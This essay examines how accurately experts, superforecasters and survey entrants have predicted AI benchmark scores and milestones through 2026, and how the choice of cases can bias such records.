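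After the first year, Steinhardt assumed AI researchers were even worse than the professional forecasters, but the people who knew AI looked better after the second. He suspects the difference is partly due to effort, because his low opinion of researchers came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were written down, with something at stake. Anyone who forecast after June 2022 could also have seen the first year's results, though not everybody had noticed them.

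Even fixed rules leave some room for luck. Steinhardt's rules for MATH banned calculators and certain training data. The paper that set the 2023 record also included a technique, worth about 10%, that broke the data rule. If he had allowed it, the result would probably have been above his median instead of below it. One contestant skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI published it. The score was no surprise to people like him, so the size of a public surprise depends partly on how long companies keep their results private.

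### No lean overall on Metaculus

Steinhardt's four benchmarks cover only test scores. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at a wider set of 111 questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of those 69, he worked out the percentile of the combined forecast at which the result fell, reversing the scale where a lower number meant faster progress. An unbiased forecaster's results should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and these were consistent with that.

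When he split the questions by type, he found two opposite errors that had roughly cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, though that could have been chance.

Prieto doubts that all these measures are informative about AI. One concerned the world's top supercomputers, but these mostly run scientific simulations, and some have no graphics processors. Another, the number of papers posted in six months, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Excluding those questions strengthens the evidence that forecasters underestimate progress. But choosing which questions to exclude after the results are known makes it easy to keep the ones that support a preferred conclusion.

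The forecasts were not very accurate, and they erred in both directions. They did better on only about 70% of the questions than a forecast that treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely, and they scored well below the site's average for questions of this kind. When they were too high, they tended to be much too high, with the result below their 10th percentile. Earlier checks had found no consistent bias either. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred, and a smaller tournament from 2019 and 2020 showed no bias.

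### The 2022 tournament and the Olympiad

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered questions about threats to humanity. They forecast and discussed the questions in four stages, and the organisers rewarded them both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

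| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages make the experts' forecasts look worse than they were. If the benchmark figures are the chances forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the real one, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 50% over many such questions. The experts averaged 30% on the three benchmarks, which is a mild tendency to underestimate the scores, and the superforecasters averaged 12%, which is a strong one.

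The Olympiad question was different because it had a yes-or-no answer. The experts had given the gold medals of July 2025 a chance of about one in 12 and the superforecasters about one in 43, so the medals were a moderate surprise to the experts and a large one to the superforecasters. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high, which is a good reason to trust them more on this question but a fairly weak reason to trust them more on AI in general.

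The superforecasters did poorly partly because they had not kept up with recent results. In the first stage they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because many of them hadn't noticed that a system had just scored 50%. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

Both groups also underestimated spending on training, which may have affected several of their answers. They thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, as Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023. The experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after the discussion. Cotra expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. Anyone who expects training budgets to stop growing soon has a reason to expect slow progress on every test where larger models do better.

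These forecasters were too optimistic about at least two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution about technology therefore doesn't explain their errors on AI, and the explanation must be specific to AI, or at least to software.

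Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. The organisers had hoped to learn whose views of the distant future deserved more trust, but they found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The results therefore give no reason to adopt the views of either the more worried or the less worried participants.

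Those beliefs were about risk, though, and a person can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe. A tournament question closer to timelines was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

### People who expected fast progress

The website AI Digest ran a survey for 2025 that asked entrants what would happen during the year and when they expected HLMI, so their short-range accuracy can be compared with their timelines. The 421 entrants came mostly through its newsletter and social media. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected HLMI by 2030. The median AI researcher in 2023 would have considered that very early.

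| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
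| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was being prepared. The organisers added some of these scores several weeks after the survey opened, so early entrants who relied on the older ones started from figures that were too low.

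Epoch AI considers the error on revenue the most striking result of the survey. Revenue ended the year at nearly twice the forecast. The forecast was low partly because its starting figure of $4.7 billion relied on a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion. Many entrants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

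The survey's entrants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers from its models. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26. That is about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to mean much.

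People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the others did, but they were no more accurate. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. This weakens the case for shortening timelines because of the year's results, and equally the case for lengthening them. The two sides can keep disagreeing about HLMI through many years of benchmark results if they mainly disagree about how far benchmarks reflect practical use.

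### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's entrants were volunteers with a strong interest in the subject. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, is a better guide to the opinions governments are likely to hear. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*) recruited 339 experts, including much-cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Roughly every month, they put new questions to these experts, and to superforecasters and members of the public for comparison.

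In 2025 the panel expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. The average expert put 23% on a "rapid" scenario for 2030 and 28% on one in which AI hardly improved on its level at the time. (The panellists were asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, so these figures are not quite probabilities.)

Several of the panel's forecasts soon proved too low. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. About 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of at least 90%, so they had expected a similar score, though not so early.

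The results for hard programming problems came even faster. In November and December 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed. A reader's comment on that article makes the jump look smaller. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, but between them they had solved three. The score was still more than double the forecast for 2026. (Todd's higher figure for about the same date presumably comes from a different set of problems, since the site keeps changing them.)

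### A Millennium problem by 2027

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) details the panel's forecast for the Millennium Prize problems, which shows how experts arrived at low numbers. In August and September 2025, they gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the problems by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution a year later. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

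Many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities had pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of about 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution is 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030, almost exactly the panel's figures. The median expert's forecast for AI therefore roughly matched the historical rate for solutions by anybody, as though AI would not change that rate before the 2030s.

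Some of the panellists who gave low forecasts had a second reason. The prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award, and these panellists counted only the award as success. That reading made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do, so their forecasts reflect how they read the rules more than what they expected from AI. Because of the same delay, AI may have solved the problems without yet meeting a strict version of the question.

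The high forecasters often relied on a January 2025 statement by Hassabis, whose company was working with mathematicians on one of the problems. He said they were close to solving it and might need a year or a year and a half. The low forecasters preferred the president of the institute that awards the prize, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. A different company solved the problem about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, so in this case his statement was the better guide, even though his company had an interest in the outcome.

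### What the panel changed in 2026

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists answered a question for a second time in April and May 2026. The question was about how much AI will matter by 2040, although the title suggests it was about the date of AGI. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the people who answered both times moved by no more than one point. The experts' revision was small even though they had seen AI beat several of their forecasts.

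The AGI question was new, so there are no earlier answers to compare with. It defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical work in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' date was 2047.

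Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts' conditional figures were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median is about 2057. That is a decade later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, even though HLMI includes physical work and should be harder.

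In the same wave, panellists forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, just above the public's forecast and somewhat below the other two.

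In the next wave, experts forecast when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. They gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. That didn't count, because the company had already released them, but it was similar enough to suggest that the panel may also be underestimating how fast governments will react. The June and July wave, covered in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits and gave no new date for AGI.

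The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI's predictions with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a July 2026 analysis that found AI level with the superforecasters.

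Superforecasters had warned that an early win on ForecastBench might not mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) lists their objections: many questions favour whoever has the most data, the human standard comes from a single exercise, and one of the many AI entries may pass by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objections are reasonable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which people and AI systems answered the same questions. Ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by a margin too small to distinguish from chance, and four of the professionals beat every AI system. AI is ahead of the panel's schedule here too, though by less than the July result suggests.

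### Extrapolation against judgement

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters beat neither a formula that continued the existing trend nor one that assumed no change. Combining their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the combined forecasts still did not beat the trend formula. These results cover all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate. The formulas did well partly because many of the quantities moved slowly or the unlikely events didn't happen, but assuming no change would have produced a very poor forecast for the MATH benchmark.

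Some AI forecasts are clearer cases in which people would have done better to follow the trend. Epoch AI thinks entrants underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, partly because they judged by how hard the problems looked instead of extending the trend in existing scores. Other entrants expected companies to hide high scores.

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts are another case. From 2019 to 2025, METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled a little less than twice a year. If the 80% horizon grew at the same pace from 1.5 hours in April 2026, it would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of the year and eight hours in the summer of 2027. The experts' forecast for the end of 2026 was close to that trend, but their median date for eight hours was 2030, which oddly requires progress to slow sharply right after 2026. Some experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown.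 Others may have extended the trend over the months they could picture and then chosen a round number for the later date.

Extrapolating a trend also fails when the pace changes. When the 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who came third of the 421 in AI Digest's survey, forecast what it would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up. About a month later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. In the revenue forecasts, extending the usual growth rate also gave a figure that was much too low.

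A trend that fits is easy to find once the answer is known. After the Olympiad, a forum post titled *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued that METR's data on software tasks could have been used to predict the gold medals. A commenter objected that a trend in software engineering cannot simply be extended to competition mathematics. In 2021, a forecaster could have relied on an equally respectable trend for the MATH benchmark and been badly wrong. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* reported that scores rose only slowly as models grew, and argued that substantial progress would need better algorithms.

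Steinhardt's successful forecast in 2022 combined the two approaches. He looked at past rates of improvement, listed specific things that might raise the scores, and estimated how much each would add. Most of them happened. He forgot that larger models usually train on more data as well, but his distributions were wide enough to absorb the mistake.

### Who was too cautious, and about what

Superforecasters were the most cautious group in the 2022 tournament, but they no longer are on every question. In LEAP's 2026 wave, they gave earlier dates than the experts for both an eight-hour time horizon and AGI, and they had raised their estimate of AI's importance by about twice as much as the experts had. It would therefore be a mistake to correct their newer forecasts by as much as their 2022 ones.

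AI Digest's entrants, who followed AI closely and expected a lot from it, forecast 2025 benchmark results without a large bias. LEAP's experts were better known and did worse on the questions with results so far, although the two groups answered different questions about different periods. Most of LEAP's forecasts are for 2030 or later, so for now they can be proved too low but not too high. This doesn't explain the error in the 14% forecast for programming, which was for 2026.

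Forecast errors depend on what is being measured at least as much as on who is forecasting. Forecasters most consistently underestimated results on tests of language, mathematics and programming, and they sometimes underestimated revenue. They overestimated computing power, public concern and the robustness of image recognition. A single correction for all AI forecasts is therefore hard to defend. Errors were large in 2022, smaller in 2023 for well-informed forecasters and in 2025 for AI Digest's entrants, and large again in 2026.

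Many of these misses share a cause, as did the milestones that ChatGPT met. Better language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU in 2022, and further progress in language models led to all four AI surprises in the persuasion tournament. LEAP's panelists underestimated how quickly AI's reasoning would improve, which led to their errors on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the Millennium problems. MATH and MMLU also appear in two of the contests. The dozens of settled questions may therefore include only a handful of separate surprises.

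Milestones that surprise nobody who follows the field should hardly move a forecast. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast, and how particular results would change that estimate. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts would put the chance at about 20% and the superforecasters at 18%. Both groups thought that better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would barely change their estimates, because many of them already expected AI to master it by 2027. A few months later, AI passed the human score on that benchmark.

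## How the choice of cases biases the record

Some ways of choosing cases make AI forecasters look too cautious, and others make them look too hopeful. Two people can grade forecasts honestly and still reach opposite conclusions if one collects milestones that arrived early and the other collects predicted milestones that arrived late or not at all. A grader can correct for most of these effects, but usually only with information recorded before the outcome.

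### Milestones that haven't happened yet

Suppose forecasters expect AI to reach each of ten milestones in ten years, and it reaches them after 4, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 16 years. The average wait is ten years, so the average error is zero. But someone who lists the milestones reached by the end of year 8 will find only three, which came six, four and two years early, an average of four years.

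The late milestones are missing from the list because AI has not reached them yet, a bias called censoring. Waiting reduces this bias only slowly. By the end of year 12, AI has reached eight of the ten milestones, and those eight still came 1.25 years early on average.

A grader who listed all ten milestones at the start would report at year 8 that AI had reached three and that none of the other seven was overdue. With only median dates, she couldn't yet tell whether the forecasts were biased. If the forecasters had also given each milestone a 30% chance of arriving by year 8, she could compare the three arrivals with the expected number, which is also three.

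Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while many of the patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which counts each unfinished case for as long as anyone has watched it. The method is most useful when the forecasts have different ages. Suppose five of the ten forecasts are thirteen years old, with true waits of 6, 9, 10, 12 and 16 years, and the other five are seven years old, with true waits of 4, 8, 10, 11 and 14. The grader sees five arrivals with an average wait of 8.2 years, which looks nearly two years early. Survival analysis instead works out what share of milestones is still outstanding after each length of wait:

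- After 4 years, one of the ten has arrived, which leaves 90%.
- After 6 years, one of the other nine arrives, which leaves 90% × 8/9 = 80%.
- After 7 years, the four younger milestones still outstanding drop out of the calculation, because nobody has watched them for longer than that. Four older ones remain.
- After 9 years, one of those four arrives, which leaves 80% × 3/4 = 60%.
- After 10 years, one of the last three arrives, which leaves 60% × 2/3 = 40%.

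The share of milestones still outstanding falls below half at ten years, so the estimated median wait is ten years, as the forecasters predicted. The calculation assumes that the newer milestones are about as hard as the older ones and that the pace of progress hasn't changed, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI. It also requires data on outstanding milestones, so it can't correct the bias in a list that contains only successes.

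Readers can easily detect censoring by comparing the grading date with the forecast dates. Censoring explains why Alexander could find no late milestones in the 2022 survey. Cotra's August grading of her 2026 predictions has a milder form of the problem, because a success could be counted by August but a failure couldn't be counted until the end of December.

### The most pessimistic expert

Suppose ten experts expect AI to reach a milestone in 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 years. Their median forecast is 11 years, which turns out to be exactly right. A journalist writing about the success can still quote the expert who said 20 years and was nine years too late. A journalist writing in year 3 about AI's broken promises could have quoted the one who said two years. With a hundred experts to choose from, both quotations would probably be more extreme.

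A writer discussing Go could cite Hut's prediction of a hundred years or Bowling's of at most five, which is why Brundage called the evidence for a long wait "cherry-picked".

A reader can detect selective quotation by asking how the writer found the expert and whether anyone else answered the same question at about the same time. Using the median of all the answers corrects for it. If nobody collected the other answers, the quotation shows only that one informed person could be that wrong.

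### Tasks that are easy to score

People who choose milestones want to be able to tell when AI has reached them, so they favour tasks with clear rules and results. Those features also make a task easier for AI. In reinforcement learning, a program attempts a task repeatedly and adjusts itself according to its score, so it can practise any task that a computer can score. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* contrasts chess with the open-world western Red Dead Redemption, in which it isn't obvious what winning would mean.

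People also put more effort into well-known tests. Epoch AI mentions that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that tests whether AI can fix software bugs. Cotra acknowledged on Planned Obsolescence that she chose her ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that this made them disproportionately easy for AI.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes work that such tests leave out. Real tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes along the way, and colleagues disagree afterwards about whether the result was good.

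A list of easily scored tasks makes AI progress look faster than it is on work in general. Such a list makes forecasts look too late only if the forecasters overlooked how much clear scoring would help. The Metaculus results suggest that they did, since forecasters there expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much on several other measures. Someone grading forecasts can check for this by scoring benchmark questions separately from the others. A fuller correction would be to draw tasks at random from descriptions of ordinary jobs and pay people to judge the results, but that costs far more than running a benchmark.

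Recording a milestone as soon as any model's test score passes a threshold also tends to make the recorded date too early, because the scores are imprecise. Lee reports that METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was that it could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but that the plausible range ran from 5 hours to 66. An overestimate can make the recorded date months too early, while an underestimate causes less error because another model will soon be tested. The grader can avoid this bias by waiting until the bottom of the range passes the threshold.

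### Angry Birds and the question of who tried

The 2016 survey's most confident wrong forecast was about Angry Birds, a mobile game in which players launch birds from a catapult to knock down structures and hit the pigs inside. The researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to master the game before it reached any other milestone on the list.

The usual explanation for AI's failure at Angry Birds is that no leading lab tried, though others have. *Angry Birds as a Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* describes a competition, held every year since 2012, to build a program that can play new levels as well as the best humans, given only screenshots of the game. Years of failure in that competition are some evidence that the task is harder than it looks. But the survey's question was what one of the best-funded labs could do in a year, and the competition doesn't show that because no such lab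 took part.

A later test of general-purpose models can't either. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) showed models a screenshot of each of 34 levels and had them choose the angle and power of every shot. The models did much worse than a human player, but nobody had trained them for the game.

If no lab seriously attempts a task, forecasters can look too optimistic about AI when they were wrong only about what labs would choose to work on. The analyst who scored the 2016 survey counted ten milestones as met. After less than 15 minutes' thought, he guessed that a year of effort by top labs would have had a 40% to 50% chance of raising that count to twelve, by meeting two from a group of four that included Angry Birds and laundry.

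The milestones that labs do attempt can distort the record in the opposite direction. A company tends to pick problems it thinks are ready to be solved. If it tries five hard tasks and announces only the one that works, the public sees an early success and no failures. A grader should therefore sort milestones into those AI has met, those a well-funded team has tried and failed to meet, and those no such team has tried. The grader should then check whether the conclusion changes when the last group is left out.

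### Surprises make news

Suppose that of twenty milestones, five arrive early, ten arrive roughly when forecasters expected, and five arrive late. If newspapers cover four of the early ones, one of those on time and one of the late ones, their readers will think that two-thirds of milestones arrive early, when only a quarter do.

Even a milestone that arrives on schedule can seem surprising. AI began writing good school essays in the year given by researchers' median forecast from 2016, yet Alexander notes that the media called the rise of ChatGPT "shocking" and "breathtaking".

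Specialists also talk more about surprises. *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), a talk at a workshop on AI and mathematics, discussed the MATH benchmark, where scores had far exceeded the forecast. MATH was the natural choice for that audience, and Steinhardt promised to cover what people shouldn't conclude from it. But anyone who knows his forecasting contest only through MATH won't know that AI did worse than forecast on the robustness benchmark.

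*The 99th percentile illusion in AI* argues that people judge AI by its most impressive outputs, because those are the ones that spread. A striking demonstration may be the best of many attempts, and if so, a grader who accepts it will record the milestone too early. Asking for a success rate avoids this error. A search of the news will also mostly turn up surprises, so to correct for publicity in general, the grader has to start from a list of milestones and look up each one.

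### Failed promises and missing sceptics

Broken promises also get news coverage, which helps to explain AI Forecast Ledger's tally of one success in five. A complete list shows a higher success rate. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with up to about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades every one a year later. Of the 69 predictions it has graded since 2018, it judged 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong.

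That is 48% fully right, compared with 20% for the ledger. Five predictions are too few for a firm comparison, and the State of AI Report grades its own predictions. Its latest grades include five partial successes out of ten, so the score for that year ranges from 20% if those count as wrong to 70% if they count as right.

The authors say their misses were mostly about timing. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this took longer. Most of their predictions are that something will happen within a year, so the grades show when they expected an event too soon much more easily than when they expected it too late. If an event they expected in eleven months happens in two, they record a success.

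Predictions of early AI are also more likely to reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect human-level AI in ten years are more worried about it than people who expect it in a hundred, so they write about it more. Publishers are probably also keener to print their work. And people tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share.

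The record is also biased because graders often don't count denials as predictions. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. One collection of forecasts included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's prediction that no computer would pass by then.

A record of predictions can be biased even if the collector makes no mistake. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others will have no reason to. Someone who read all ten books would find about five predictions, all for the first half of the century.

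Including sceptics' predictions can change a record noticeably. In her collection *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata marked only one prediction about 2025 as correct without qualification. It came from a sceptic, Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year.

These effects make past forecasters look more optimistic than they were and could wrongly persuade people to lengthen their timelines. The remedy is to count every statement that a milestone won't arrive by a given date as a forecast, or to use surveys, in which people answer even if they have nothing striking to say. AI Impacts estimates, very roughly, that the median date in public statements is less than a decade earlier than in surveys.

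Surveys of experts can't correct for the tendency of optimists to become experts. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that the median forecast of researchers working on AGI was about two decades earlier than that of other AI researchers. AI Impacts treats such gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias, because the AGI researchers may know more. If the bias is real, a milestone that arrives before AI researchers expected is stronger evidence of fast progress than one that arrives before outsiders expected.

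### Successes that stop counting

After AI succeeds at something, people often decide that the task never needed intelligence. Someone who drops chess, Go and each later success from the record for this reason will be left with only AI's failures.

Such changes of mind can be reasonable, because people learn from a success how little a task required. That is a reason to revise what the milestone implies about general AI, but it doesn't change whether forecasters got the date right. A grader should therefore keep the original verdict, record the harder task as a new milestone and collect new forecasts for it.

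It helps to say in advance what success on a test would mean, as the researcher François Chollet did for ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles whose rules an AI must work out as it plays. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports the launch of the test, on which the best models scored below 1%. Chollet said that AI passed existing tests easily because they measured knowledge more than reasoning, and that any rapid improvement on the new one would be real progress towards AGI.

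According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the puzzles by September 2026, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. Dismissing the puzzles now as another narrow skill would contradict what Chollet said before the result was known. The scores also count against a claim by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues, quoted in Popular Science, that a language model is almost certain to fail at a game it hasn't seen before.

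People can loosen a definition as well as tighten it. After Astra's release, the chief executive of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. A grader who accepted their claims would record AGI as arriving decades earlier than most experts forecast. Using a fixed definition guards against both loosening and tightening.

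### Successes that nobody sees

Some successes never enter the record, and the birthday party among Cotra's predictions may be one of them.

Missing evaluations can also affect how accurate a numerical forecast appears. The forecast for RE-Bench in AI Digest's 2025 survey looks almost perfect, but it may have been too low. Epoch AI notes that the best recorded score came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if anyone had tested them.

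AI may have become able to reach a milestone before its first public success. If the best models failed a test in January and one passed in June, AI became able to pass at some point between those dates, and the grader should record that range. This five-month uncertainty can matter a great deal for a one-year forecast but hardly at all for a twenty-year forecast.

Strict wording also delays verdicts. One of the survey's programming milestones required an AI to write a sorting program given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models could do this, but they had trained on public code that contains many sorting programs. One grader thought this disqualified them. Another took "given" to mean given at the time of the task, and counted the milestone as met.

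Graders can also apply a stricter standard than the survey's wording. One planned to mark speech transcription as unmet because AI wasn't as good as the best human transcribers, although the survey required only that it match a typical person.

Grading each milestone on both its strictest and loosest reasonable readings helps show whether the choice of reading matters. Cotra's Planned Obsolescence article includes one case where it does and one where it doesn't. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after months of play, and in June the model Fable finished a similar Pokémon game in about 50 hours. Only Fable's time is close to what a ten-year-old would need, so the strict reading puts the milestone about a month later than the loose one. For the card game Slay the Spire 2, one project used software built for the game, which Cotra's wording seems to rule out. Its AI players won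 six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, so they would have missed her standard of a top player even if the software were allowed.

### Assembling a fair record

A person who wants to know whether forecasters lean early or late could proceed as follows.

1. Write the list of milestones before anyone knows the outcomes, and include tasks that are awkward to score.
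2. Ask a defined group of people for their forecasts, as probabilities for several dates, and keep every answer, including "never".
3. Fix the test of success and choose a grader who made none of the forecasts.
4. Note which milestones well-funded teams have tried to reach, including the attempts that failed.
5. Set the grading dates in advance. On each one, go through the whole list and compare the number of milestones met with the number that the probabilities implied.
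6. Where a verdict or a date is uncertain, give both readings or the full range.

No common source of evidence meets all of these conditions.

| Condition | Anecdotes | Researcher surveys | Contests | Self-graded predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List fixed in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Wide range of tasks | No | Yes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| All answers kept | No | Yes | Yes | One person or team only |
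| Clear test of success | Sometimes | Often not | Usually | Often not |
| Independent grader | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Failed attempts noted | Rarely | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Outstanding milestones counted | No | Yes, if the grader includes them | Yes | Usually |

Forecasting contests are the most reliable source for judging whether predictions were right, but they mainly cover test scores. The surveys cover a much wider range of tasks, from laundry to novels, but there is more dispute about which of them AI has achieved. Self-graded predictions are useful when the forecaster publishes the whole list in advance and grades all of it, as Cotra and the State of AI Report do, though each list shows the errors of only one person or team. An anecdote such as Go can show that large errors are possible, but not how common they are.

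The most serious gap in the record is milestones that no leading lab has seriously attempted. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a leading lab could reach it within a year of trying, so forecasters didn't have to guess companies' plans. But anyone grading the forecasts has to guess what would have happened if a leading lab had spent a year on a task such as Angry Birds.

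## Whether early milestones bear on general AI

Even an unbiased record of milestones would show only how well people predict when AI will do particular tasks. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires AI to be able to do every task, so an early success on one task should change the expected date only if something links that task to HLMI. Three links are plausible, and each needs different evidence.

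- The method behind the milestone may work on many other tasks. To show this, someone would have to get the same system, or one with very little rebuilding, to succeed in fields its makers did not have in mind.
- The milestone may speed up AI research. To show this, researchers would have to get more done with the new ability than without it.
- The forecasters who put the milestone too late may have made the same mistake about HLMI. To show this, one would need evidence that people who are too cautious about narrow tasks are also too cautious about broad ones.

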